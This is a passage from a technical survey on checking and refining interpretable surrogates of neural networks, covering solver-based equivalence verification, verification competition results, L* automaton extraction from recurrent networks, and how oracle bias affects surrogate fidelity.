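An auditor could already rely on two of the four rules, even though the tree as a whole is still wrong.

The last possible outcome is a timeout, which leaves open whether the network and the tree agree on the top class. An optimizing query can still provide a useful bound on the score, which the solver maintains while it runs, whereas a query that only searches for any disagreement provides none. Suppose the solver stops in a class 1 leaf after proving that the score can't fall below −0.3. The network may still disagree with the tree there, but by a margin of at most 0.3. If the user chose a minimum margin of 0.5 at the outset, that leaf needs no further checking.

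### Why the cost explodes

A network with $n$ ReLUs that can switch has up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for 84 ReLUs. Solvers skip most combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved that top-class equivalence is also coNP-complete.

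The solver's problem is hard even when the surrogate is simple. For a tree with a single leaf, the solver still has to decide whether the network ever picks a class other than the leaf's inside a box, which is a standard NP-complete verification problem. But a tree adds no ReLUs, so the formula has about half as many as one that compares two networks of similar size.

Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems can still be manageable in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. But if each additional ReLU doubles the work, a millionfold speedup only lets a solver handle about 20 more ReLUs in the same time.

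### Tests on pairs of networks

Most experiments compare two networks rather than a network and a tree. Teuber and colleagues (2021) tested a MILP encoding against their own method, path enumeration, which passes a set of inputs through the networks and splits it whenever a ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so a linear program can compare them.

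The researchers used nine pairs of networks. Four came from an aircraft collision avoidance system with five inputs and up to 300 hidden neurons, and five classified handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels. For each pair, they found 100 disagreements by random sampling, drew a box around each, and gave every method two minutes per box to find a counterexample.

| Method | Counterexamples in 900 boxes | Seconds per counterexample |
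|---|---|---|
| Path enumeration | 890 | 2.69 |
| MILP, computing ReLU bounds first | 305 | 14.91 |
| MILP, without that step | 315 | 7.21 |

The MILP solver apparently spent most of its time searching for a first feasible point, because it had to fix the binary variables before it had any candidate. However, the test is a poor guide to how well either method finds hidden disagreements, because the centre of every box was a known disagreement. Evaluating both networks at the centres would have solved all 900 cases immediately.

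For proofs, the faster method depended on the task. The MILP encoding was faster on four of the five digit pairs, taking between 4 and 386 seconds. On three of the four collision avoidance pairs, it did not finish within three hours, while path enumeration took between 85 and 327 seconds on each of the four.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues had the SMT solver Z3 search the entire input domain, with a ten-minute limit on a laptop. They compared five pairs of classifiers for 784-pixel digit images, with 30 to 600 hidden neurons per pair. Z3 took 17 to 118 seconds to find an image that the two networks classified differently for four of the pairs, and ran out of memory on the fifth. Separately trained networks probably disagree on a large share of all possible pixel patterns, which would make these counterexamples easy to find.

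Proofs were much harder to obtain. When the researchers changed one of the smallest classifier's 7,960 parameters, Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs stayed within a generous tolerance, but it couldn't determine in ten minutes whether the two versions always picked the same class. When they changed two parameters, it couldn't settle either question. On a task with ten-bit inputs, Z3 took 182 seconds to prove that two networks with 65 hidden neurons in total always picked the same class, and it timed out on pairs with totals of 300 and 420. Ten bits allow only 1,024 inputs, so comparing the networks on every input would have been far quicker.

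### Bounding the difference directly

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, propagates a box of inputs through two networks together and bounds the difference between them at every layer. If the final bounds are too loose, it halves the box and repeats the computation on each half. This works well when the networks have similar weights, because it keeps information about what they share, most of which bounding each network separately and then subtracting would lose.

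The researchers compared networks with their pruned copies, using an output tolerance and a two-minute limit. The collision avoidance set had 306 queries, and the digit set had 701 on a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons. Each cell lists proofs first, then counterexamples.

| Tool | Collision avoidance | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 |
| α,β-CROWN, a general verifier | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 |
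| Marabou, an SMT-based verifier | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 |
| Path enumeration | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 |
| MILP encoding | 16 / 3 | not run in full |

VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN on the collision avoidance queries that both tools solved. On the digits, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, probably because it also runs adversarial attacks.

Little of VeryDiff's advantage carries over to readable surrogates, because the method needs two networks with the same number of layers and similar weights. Bounding the difference between the networks also slowed it down on top-class equivalence. For a tree, it is better to run a general verifier on one leaf at a time.

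### What verifiers handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN also won the latest annual competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest figure is misleading for surrogate refinement, though, because the problems on that network concern small changes to individual images, whereas a leaf of a shallow tree may cover half the input domain. A better guide is a set of control problems in which a property has to hold over the whole range of states. Those networks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

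One benchmark, LinearizeNN, checks a surrogate directly. Its designers approximated a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region. The verifier must prove that in each region

$$Ax + b + u_{\text{low}} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u_{\text{high}},$$

where $Ax + b$ is the linear model and the two $u$ terms set the allowed error. The network has four inputs and about 203,000 parameters, and the time limits for the 60 checks average 15 minutes. The competition's older file format couldn't relate an output to an input, so the designers added connections that carry the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. The same trick works for any surrogate with linear leaves.

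Timeouts are still common on image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks (5%) undecided, and the share reached 14% for one network. These networks were trained with methods designed to make such proofs possible, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably produce more timeouts.

### Exact extraction from binarized networks

A binarized network has weights of 1 or −1, and each neuron outputs a single bit. A neuron is on exactly when a weighted sum of bits reaches a threshold:

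$$y \;\leftrightarrow\; \sum_i w_i x_i + b \ge 0.$$

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) encoded binarized neural networks exactly as Boolean formulas. A SAT solver, which decides whether a Boolean formula has a solution, can therefore be a complete oracle for them without rounding.

With this oracle, a learner in the style of Angluin's L\* can compile the network into an ordered binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree that tests the input bits in a fixed order, with identical branches merged. The learner proposes a diagram, and the solver searches a chosen region for an input on which the diagram and the network differ. The learner uses each such counterexample to add a distinction that the diagram lacked. When the solver proves that no counterexamples remain, the diagram matches the network on every input in that region.

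The region might contain every image within a certain number of pixel flips of a given digit. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels has about 2.8 million such images for up to three flips, which a computer can simply enumerate, but about 380 billion for up to six. The finished diagram also makes it easy to count the inputs in the region that the network misclassifies, compute their probability and look for features they share.

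The method has two serious limits. First, a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of input bits, and one with thousands of nodes is barely readable, though still exact. Second, the solver scales poorly to larger networks. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that the usual encoding can produce millions of clauses for a few hundred neurons. Their solver handles each neuron's threshold directly, and ran nine times faster than earlier methods that also produce checkable proofs.

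### Which disagreements a solver returns

Unlike sampling, a solver's search is not weighted toward common inputs. In the ten-dimensional example, it returns a point from a region that random inputs would almost never reach. Whether such a counterexample justifies a branch in a ten-leaf tree depends entirely on whether the input domain excludes unrealistic inputs.

A query for any disagreement returns the first one the solver finds, which depends on its search order. Linear programming tends to produce points where several constraints hold with equality, so the answer may be a borderline case such as (0.921, 1). An optimizing query returns the most extreme disagreement, which often lies at a corner of the leaf. With 20 features, that could be a person with the highest possible age, income and number of children. Some verifiers run a gradient attack before attempting a proof, so the counterexamples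 found this way share the bias of gradient search.

Successive counterexamples can also be nearly identical. If the learner corrects only a box of side 0.001 around (1, 1), the next optimizing query returns (0.999, 1). The user can prevent this by blocking a region around each earlier counterexample $c$, so that any new one must differ from $c$ by at least $r$ in at least one feature. With $r = 0.05$, the next answer in the uncorrected tree is (0.95, 1). With $r = 0.1$, the solver finds nothing, although the whole triangle of disagreements remains. The loop must therefore remove the blocks before it treats an empty answer as proof that no disagreements remain. Each block can add two binary variables per feature, so there is good reason to keep only a few.

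Another remedy, suggested by Teuber and colleagues, is to extract the region of disagreement around a counterexample and sample from it. The other oracles don't provide the information this requires. A counterexample fixes which ReLUs are on and off. With those states held constant the network is linear, so the surrounding disagreements form a region with flat sides that the user can write down. In the running example, setting $a = 1$ gives exactly the triangle $19x_1 + 20x_2 \ge 37.5$. The region shows how far the error extends, and the learner can draw several points from it without another search. In a large network each region may be tiny, but the method takes little effort to try.

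A minimum margin removes borderline answers, and it is a linear constraint, so it costs almost nothing. With more than two classes it doesn't translate exactly into a confidence threshold. For a threshold $\delta$ and $n$ classes, an input that satisfies the margin $\ln(\delta/(1-\delta))$ can have a confidence as low as

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta(2-n) + n - 1}.$$

With five classes and a threshold of 90%, that is 69%. When Teuber and colleagues checked particle classifiers with five classes, the first counterexample found was below the threshold in 62 of 1,600 queries. Further search found a genuine counterexample for 52 of those queries.

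Plausibility is harder to express, because a density such as a mixture of Gaussians isn't linear. Simple rules are a good start, such as that a capital gain can't be negative or that parts must add up to a total. The user can also ask for the disagreement closest to a stored record, measured by the sum of the changes to all features. For the record (0.8, 0.9), the answer is (0.921, 1), or (0.974, 1) with a minimum margin of 1. Both are closer to the record than (1, 1) is.

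### When the solver is wrong

A solver's proof can be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs in its code. MILP solvers treat a binary variable as 0 if it is within a small tolerance, often $10^{-5}$. In the running example, a needlessly loose bound of $U = 10{,}000$ can then let a ReLU that should be off output 0.1, which lowers the score by 2 and creates a false counterexample almost anywhere in the right-hand leaf. Tight bounds prevent this error, and running both models on the returned input exposes it.

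False proofs are more dangerous because that check can't reveal them. While developing path enumeration, Teuber and colleagues found that a linear programming solver could return very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before, or report that the problem had no solution. They therefore confirmed every "no solution" result at least once with exact fractions. In a later comparison, they found 13 cases in which Marabou returned a false counterexample while every other tool proved equivalence. They also warn that no available equivalence verifier has a sound argument covering floating-point rounding.

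The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a correct one. Since 2026, the organizers have required each counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly, and they rerun the network in a fixed software environment. If the output then misses the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of points very close to a boundary can still depend on the details of the computation. When refining a surrogate, requiring a small minimum margin avoids most of these cases.

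The competition also includes 100 artificial networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable. A user can run a similar test by planting a disagreement in a copy of the surrogate, such as a small box with the wrong class, and checking that the solver finds it. This is especially worthwhile with new tools such as Vibecheck, a verifier that took second place in 2026 and was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

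The strongest safeguard is a proof that a separate program can check. Yang and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for binarized networks, and it certified 99% of the benchmark queries that had no solution. It exposed a bug in their solver during development. They report that no fully verified proof checker exists for conventional network verifiers. For an ordinary ReLU network, the practical substitute is therefore to run a second, independently written verifier on the most important leaves.

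## Comparing oracles on the same recurrent networks

Research on recurrent networks offers the clearest comparison of oracles because most of it uses the same learner, L\*, which builds an automaton from the network's outputs by fixed rules. If two oracles found every counterexample, L\* would return the same automaton with both. Any difference between the final automata must therefore come from the oracles or their time limits.

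### How L\* builds an automaton

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and after each one updates its hidden state, a vector that depends on everything read so far. A final layer converts this vector into "accept" or "reject". LSTMs and GRUs are the two most common recurrent networks. A finite automaton works in much the same way, but it has a finite number of states instead of a continuous space of them.

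L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate automaton matches the network on every string, so the oracle has to search for a counterexample.

The learner keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and each entry records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because the network accepts one and rejects the other when a certain suffix is added to both.

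Take a network that accepts only strings without a 0. L\* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and only suffix. The network accepts the empty string and "1" but rejects "0", so "0" needs its own state. The network also rejects "00" and "01", so their rows in the table match the row for "0" and L\* adds no third state. It proposes a two-state automaton, which is correct.

If a candidate is wrong, the counterexample gives L\* a new suffix that separates two prefixes it had merged, and the next candidate has at least one more state. L\* adds states only on this kind of evidence, so when it proposes an automaton with 50 states, no automaton with fewer can match the network exactly.

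### Three ways to search for a counterexample

The oracle that Weiss and colleagues designed uses the network's hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Divide the space of hidden states into regions, and treat each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton. At the start there is only one region.
2. Explore strings from the shortest upwards, following each one through the network and the candidate together. Note which candidate state goes with each region.
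3. If the network and the candidate disagree on a string along the way, return it.
4. If two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, end in the same region but in different candidate states, find a suffix $s$ after which the candidate accepts one and rejects the other. Run the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$.
5. If the candidate is wrong about either string, return that string. If it is right about both, the network itself treats $w_1$ and $w_2$ differently, so the region is too large. Split it and go back to step 2.
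6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the candidate.

The hidden states help most in step 4. Suppose the network has learned balanced parentheses, and the candidate handles only one level of nesting. After "(" and after "(()", one parenthesis is open, so the network's two hidden states are probably similar and share a region. The candidate, however, rejects every continuation of "(()". The suffix ")" separates the two prefixes, since the candidate accepts "()" and rejects "(())". The network accepts both, so "(())" is a counterexample.

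With only one region at the start, this oracle can accept a bad candidate almost immediately. Weiss and colleagues therefore made the first split much finer than the later ones, cutting the space along ten dimensions at once into up to 1,024 regions. They also tested a few known or random strings at each check. When they removed these safeguards in an extended version of the paper, average agreement with the networks on their training strings fell from 89–100% to 55–75%. The oracle's success thus depends partly on random sampling, and on three of seven standard test languages, the first counterexample came from the random strings.

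Random sampling, the second oracle, needs no access to hidden states. Neither does the third, model-guided testing, which uses the candidate automaton to build its tests. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe how they won the TAYSIR competition, a contest in extracting simple surrogates from trained networks, with a method based on this kind of testing. Each test has three parts:

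- a prefix that leads to one of the candidate's states
- a few random symbols
- a suffix from the set that tells the candidate's states apart.

The prefix brings the network to states that a random string would rarely reach. The suffix matters because a network in an unexpected state can still give the expected answer and make an error only a few symbols later. When the surrogate is a tree, sampling inside its leaf regions is similar, because each test also starts from a part of the input domain that the surrogate already treats separately.

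The prefix can make a counterexample much easier to find. Among strings of ten symbols drawn uniformly from 26 letters and two parentheses, about 1 in 4,600 is balanced with a nesting depth of two, and about 1 in 3.1 million with a depth of three. A candidate that is correct up to depth two has four states, including one for strings that can no longer become balanced, and three suffixes are enough to tell them apart. If a model-guided test picks a state and a suffix at random and puts four random symbols between the state's prefix and the suffix, it has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of producing a balanced string of depth three.

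### Balanced parentheses in 400 seconds

Weiss and colleagues compared their oracle with random sampling on this language. They trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep, until both networks classified every training string correctly. The sampler tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest. Each extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds.

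| Network | Oracle | Agreement with the network on training strings | Greatest nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden-state abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden-state abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

On the GRU, the abstraction oracle returned "))", "(())", "((()))" and so on, and L\* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. The oracle found ten counterexamples, taking between 1 and 11 seconds for each. Random sampling found "))" in 0.4 seconds and "(()i)ma" after another 32.6 seconds, then nothing more. The abstraction oracle's ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepts, so by then the search was finding places where the network departs from the intended language.

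The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, though, because the sampler drew uniform random strings, which almost never contain nested parentheses. More than half of the training strings, by contrast, were balanced. The sampled automaton for the GRU disagreed with the network on 12.88% of the training strings, so a sampler that drew from them would have needed only about eight draws on average to find the next counterexample. The experiment therefore shows only that uniform sampling fails on nested strings.

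Weiss and colleagues later tried a better distribution of test strings on a GRU trained to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of bracket. They generated the test strings from the network's own predictions and found the first counterexample in under a second. But it was 57 symbols long, and L\* didn't produce another candidate within the 400-second limit. When they capped the strings at ten symbols, L\* produced 23 automata, but the last one accepted "]]]}", which the network rejects. With the abstraction oracle, L\* learned one nesting pattern at a time and had a fairly clean automaton with 26 states after 128 seconds.

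The running time of L\* grows with the length of the longest counterexample. A long string can also expose several of the network's irregularities at once, all of which the learner then has to represent. In their first experiments, Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often inflated the automaton and generalized poorly. Their oracle therefore returns the shortest counterexample available. This rule is easy to add to any oracle for strings, for instance by deleting symbols from a counterexample while the two models still disagree.

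### Networks with perfect test scores

The abstraction oracle also exposed errors that a test set had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the oracle found that the network accepts "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds other than the one valid address that the researchers had supplied.

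The stronger oracle was good at finding bugs here, but its counterexamples did not lead to a good surrogate. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton whose agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance. The next refinement ran out of time.

A second network had to recognize the digits 1 to 5 in order with letters scattered among them, the same task that Zuurmond used. L\* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds. The abstraction oracle searched for another 85 seconds before it found "aca11", which the network wrongly accepts. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states.

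### The Tomita languages in 500 seconds

The Graz group that developed model-guided testing ran all three oracles on networks trained on the Tomita languages, seven small languages of 0s and 1s long used to test automaton extraction. Each network had two layers of 50 units and classified all its training and test strings correctly. The time limit was 500 seconds. The table's second column gives the number of states in the smallest automaton for the intended language. The later columns give the number of states in the extracted automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

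| Intended language | States needed | Abstraction | Sampling | Model-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1s | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2: "10" repeated | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3: no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s later | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4: no "000" | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5: even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6: number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
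| 7: 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

Model-guided testing produced the largest automaton on every language except the fourth, where all three oracles stopped at the intended four states. L\* adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so the networks for the other six languages can't match their intended languages exactly, despite their perfect test scores.

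The abstraction oracle did worse than sampling on four of the seven languages. On the seventh language, it accepted an automaton with two states, although the intended language needs five. An error that large should be easy to find, and sampling found it. This looks like the premature acceptance that the safeguards are meant to prevent, and it is a good reason to follow any abstraction oracle with at least a batch of random strings.

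In a separate run on the third language, both oracles used most of their tests after L\* had reached the intended five-state automaton. Reaching it took only two counterexamples, with at most ten tests for each. Finding the first counterexample to that automaton took 1,428 model-guided tests, compared with 33,929 random strings. After that, model-guided testing never needed more than 124 tests for the next counterexample and usually needed about a dozen, while random sampling needed 20,143 and then 30,111. Once L\* has a state for where the network goes wrong, model-guided tests can start from that state, but random strings still have to reach it by chance.

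Sampling reached 46 states in this run, compared with five in the table. The group's stated settings, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, allow only about 6,700 draws at the third check, so this run probably used stricter ones. The group also reports one representative run per setting instead of averages, so the exact sizes are weak evidence. The large gaps on the third and fifth languages are stronger evidence.

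### Testing automata that another oracle had accepted

Comparing sizes is indirect, because each oracle could find errors that the other misses. The Graz group therefore took automata that one oracle had accepted and tested them with another oracle, again using balanced parentheses but with newly trained networks.

The abstraction oracle found two counterexamples, "))" and "(())", and then accepted the automaton. Model-guided testing found more counterexamples to that automaton, each in 0.4 to 4.8 seconds. Random sampling also found two counterexamples before it accepted. Model-guided testing then found six more, using 15 to 354 tests for each and 166 on average. If disagreements had made up less than 0.1% of random strings, as the sampling check was meant to ensure, random testing would have needed more than 1,000 strings on average to find each one.

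A variant of model-guided testing was faster still. It chooses most symbols to move the candidate to a different state, which in the language of balanced parentheses means choosing parentheses over letters. It needed at most 14 tests per counterexample on the automaton from sampling, and at most 0.03 seconds on the one from the abstraction oracle. The group designed this variant with that language in mind, so its speed partly reflects their knowledge of it.

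These results are strong evidence that the two other oracles had stopped too early, because any valid counterexample refutes an accepted automaton. But the group didn't check whether the abstraction oracle could find errors in automata that model-guided testing had accepted. The abstraction oracle also performed very differently here than in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, where it reached depth eight. The two groups trained their networks on different data, and the Graz group limited the nesting depth. So an oracle's performance on one set of networks is a poor predictor of its performance on another, even for the same language.

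### Whether a larger automaton is a better surrogate

The Graz group treats the number of states as a measure of accuracy. The number is a sound lower bound on the network's complexity: an automaton with 3,945 states proves that one with five states misses some of the network's behaviour. But it doesn't measure how often the five-state automaton and the network disagree.

For the third Tomita language, the network and the five-state automaton disagree very rarely. If it takes about 34,000 random strings to find one disagreement, the automaton's fidelity on such strings is roughly 99.997%. This is a crude estimate from a single run, but it implies that thousands of additional states could raise that fidelity by only about 0.003 percentage points.

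The competition results of Muškardin and colleagues support the same conclusion. For one network, a 200-state automaton had an error rate of 0.12% on hidden test strings, and one with 7,708 states had a rate of 0.075%. For another, eight states were enough for a perfect score, although a stronger oracle produced an automaton with ten. For a third, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002%, yet a strong oracle found many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially.

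Time limits affect some of these comparisons more than others. On the third language, the abstraction and sampling oracles stopped at five states because they had accepted the automaton, so more time would have changed nothing. On the sixth, the automata from the abstraction and model-guided runs were probably still growing when time ran out, so the difference between 11,975 and 15,084 states may only reflect how fast each program ran.

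A longer time limit mostly gives the learner, not the oracle, more time to work. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from poorly trained networks with limits between 50 and 1,000 seconds. For the smaller LSTMs, the average automaton grew from 116 to 810 states, but agreement on the training strings rose only from 85% to 90%. The oracle took less than 1.5 seconds per check on average, while in the longest runs L\* spent more than five minutes on a single refinement. When the learner is this slow, a faster oracle saves little time, and the choice of counterexample matters more.

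A person can't read an automaton with 3,945 states, so it explains little directly, but the way an automaton grows during learning is informative. In the separate run on the third language, the successive model-guided automata had 1, 4, 5, 26, 39 and 257 states. A sudden jump, like the one from 5 to 26, suggests that the learner has captured the main pattern and is now recording the network's irregular mistakes. For most auditors, the five-state automaton and a short list of strings that the network classifies differently would be more useful than the final automaton. But if a single wrongly accepted string could do harm, the counterexamples are the main result, and the stronger oracle is worth using despite its drawbacks.

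### Later oracles that use hidden states

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) extended the abstraction oracle to networks that output a number. The surrogate is a weighted automaton, which computes its output by multiplying and adding weights along its transitions. A counterexample is a string on which the network's and the automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05.

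Their oracle fits a regression that predicts the automaton's internal weights from the network's hidden state. It starts with the strings whose predicted weights are furthest from those of any string it has already checked. When it has checked enough strings in one neighbourhood, it stops extending strings from there.

The researchers compared this guided search with a plain breadth-first search, which tries strings in order of length. On networks trained on uniformly random strings, the guided search had no clear advantage. One version of it reached a mean squared error of 0.00044 in an average of 6,394 seconds, and the longest breadth-first search reached 0.00042 in 6,549 seconds.

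The guided search did better when the training strings excluded certain patterns, for example by never returning to a symbol after leaving it. In these cases, the version that stopped searching familiar neighbourhoods soonest was the most accurate. Okudono and colleagues suggest that the other searches returned more counterexamples with the excluded patterns, and that matching the network's arbitrary output on those strings can make the surrogate worse on normal ones. For future work, they propose restricting the input domain to the permitted patterns, which would address the cause more directly.

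Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, made the abstraction oracle cheaper. Weiss and colleagues split a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between points. The newer method uses a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

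$$(h_2 - h_1) \cdot \Big(x - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\Big) = 0.$$

This requires no training. With a ten-second limit, the extracted automata agreed completely with 25 of 27 small LSTMs and 23 of 27 small GRUs on strings of up to 10 or 15 symbols. Some runs were much faster than with the older method. For example, the LSTM extraction for strings that start with 1 took 0.63 seconds, while the older method used all ten. But most runs reached the limit with either method, and the researchers give only running times for the older one, so the experiment doesn't show which finds more disagreements. There are only 65,534 strings of 0s and 1s with 1 to 15 symbols, few enough to check every one.

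In one of the failures, the language consists of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An exact automaton needs 32 states to keep track of the last five symbols. The LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly. After ten seconds, L\* had built an automaton with 28 states, but it agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

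## How the oracle's bias changes the surrogate

L\* can fix every error that a counterexample reveals, because it can always add another state. A tree limited to ten leaves often can't, so correcting one error may mean allowing another. The oracle influences which errors remain, because the kinds it returns most often count for more when the learner refits the tree.

### The mixture loss

Suppose the learner fits the surrogate to $n$ inputs drawn from the reference distribution $\mu$, plus $k$ counterexamples. The counterexamples follow a different distribution, $q$, which depends on how the oracle searches. As before, $L_\mu(s)$ is one minus the fidelity of the surrogate $s$. Let $L_q(s)$ be the share of inputs under $q$ on which $s$ disagrees with the network. A learner that treats all $n + k$ inputs alike is then minimizing

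$$L_\lambda(s) = (1-\lambda)\,L_\mu(s) + \lambda\,L_q(s), \qquad \lambda = \frac{k}{n+k}.$$

Strictly, $q$ is an average over rounds, because the oracle searches for disagreements with a surrogate that keeps changing.

If some admissible surrogate matches the network on the whole input domain, both terms are zero for it, and it is the best choice for any $\lambda$. The oracle's bias then affects how quickly the learner finds it, and how large the surrogate is if time runs out before then, as with the automata in the previous section. If no admissible surrogate matches the network, the best surrogate under the mixture may have lower fidelity than the best one under $\mu$.

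There is a limit to the damage. Let $s_0$ be the surrogate with the highest fidelity, and let $s$ be any surrogate that does at least as well as $s_0$ on the mixture. Rearranging $L_\lambda(s) \le L_\lambda(s_0)$ gives

$$L_\mu(s) - L_\mu(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(L_q(s_0) - L_q(s)\big) \;\le\; \frac{k}{n}.$$

Apart from sampling error, adding 50 counterexamples to 1,000 reference inputs can therefore cost at most five percentage points of fidelity.

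Readable surrogates are usually too small to match the network everywhere. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) considers a network whose decision boundary is a slanted plane in $d$ dimensions. With uniform inputs and thresholds on a regular grid, a rule list has to distinguish on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ grid cells to reduce disagreement with the network to $\varepsilon$. For five features and 1% disagreement, that is 100 million cells, up to a constant factor.

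### A threshold that jumps

In this example, the network has a single input, uniform on [0, 1]. It outputs class 1 for inputs above 0.5, except those from 0.90 to 0.92, and class 0 for all others. The surrogate outputs class 1 above a single threshold, which the learner picks to make the fewest errors on 1,000 reference samples.

About 20 of the samples fall in the pocket. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies only those, so its fidelity is 98%. The only serious alternative, 0.92, classifies the pocket correctly but misclassifies the roughly 400 samples between 0.5 and 0.90.

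Adding $k$ counterexamples from the pocket raises the number of errors at the 0.5 threshold to $20 + k$, while the 0.92 threshold still makes 400. Once $k$ exceeds 380, the best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.92 and fidelity falls from 98% to 60%. With 381 counterexamples, the limit derived above is a loss of 38.1 points, close to the actual loss of 38.

The jump doesn't show in the score on the training data. The surrogate gets 400 of 1,380 inputs wrong just before the jump and 400 of 1,381 just after it.

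A loop that adds one counterexample per round would take 381 rounds to reach this point, but an oracle that returns 20 pocket inputs per round takes 20 rounds. After the jump, the disagreements lie between 0.5 and 0.90. One or two counterexamples from that range move the threshold back to 0.5, and then the oracle finds the pocket again. The surrogate alternates between 98% and 60% fidelity, and which version the user receives depends on when the budget runs out.

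More splits reduce the conflict and eventually remove it:

| Splits allowed | Best tree without counterexamples | Best tree with many pocket counterexamples | Change occurs when $k$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split at 0.5, fidelity 98% | Split at 0.92, fidelity 60% | 380 |
| 2 | Split at 0.5, fidelity 98% | Splits at 0.5 and 0.90, fidelity 92% | 60 |
| 3 | Splits at 0.5, 0.90 and 0.92, fidelity 100% | The same tree | Never |

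The two-split tree loses less fidelity but gives way much sooner, because its alternative is less costly.

CART, a standard tree learner, fails slightly differently because it chooses splits to make the leaves purer rather than to minimize errors. With one split and Gini impurity, its usual measure of purity, it still splits at 0.5 when $k$ passes 380. But once $k$ exceeds 460, class 0 becomes the majority in the right-hand leaf, so the tree outputs class 0 everywhere and its fidelity is 52%. At a $k$ of about 740, the split moves to 0.90, but both leaves still output class 0, so the fidelity stays at 52%.

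### Correcting the weights

The learner can undo the bias by weighting each training input by the ratio of the reference density to the density of the mixture:

$$w(x) = \frac{\mu(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,\mu(x) + \lambda\,q(x)}.$$

The weighted error is then an estimate of $L_\mu$ alone. With 400 counterexamples spread evenly over the pocket, 420 of the 1,400 training inputs lie there, or 30% instead of 2%. The pocket is 15 times as dense as it should be, so each input in it gets a weight of 1/15, and every other input gets 1.4. The weighted errors are 28 out of 1,400 (2%) for the threshold at 0.5 and 560 out of 1,400 (40%) for the one at 0.92. These match the true error rates, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

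The formula requires $q$, the density of the points that PGD or a solver returns, which nobody knows. A rough substitute is to estimate the share of the reference distribution that falls in the region around a group of counterexamples, and to make the weights of all training inputs in that region add up to that share. If none of 1,000 reference inputs falls there, the share is probably below 0.3%.

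Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for a related problem, in which a learner picks the most informative rows from a finite pool and has only those labelled. If the pool has $N$ rows, the learner picks $M$ of them, and the $m$-th pick had probability $q_m$, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

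When all remaining rows are equally likely, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. The correction works fully only if every remaining row has some chance of selection, and an oracle that returns only disagreements gives the other rows none. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking uniformly with a small probability each time. A refinement loop can do much the same by adding a few ordinary reference inputs in every round.

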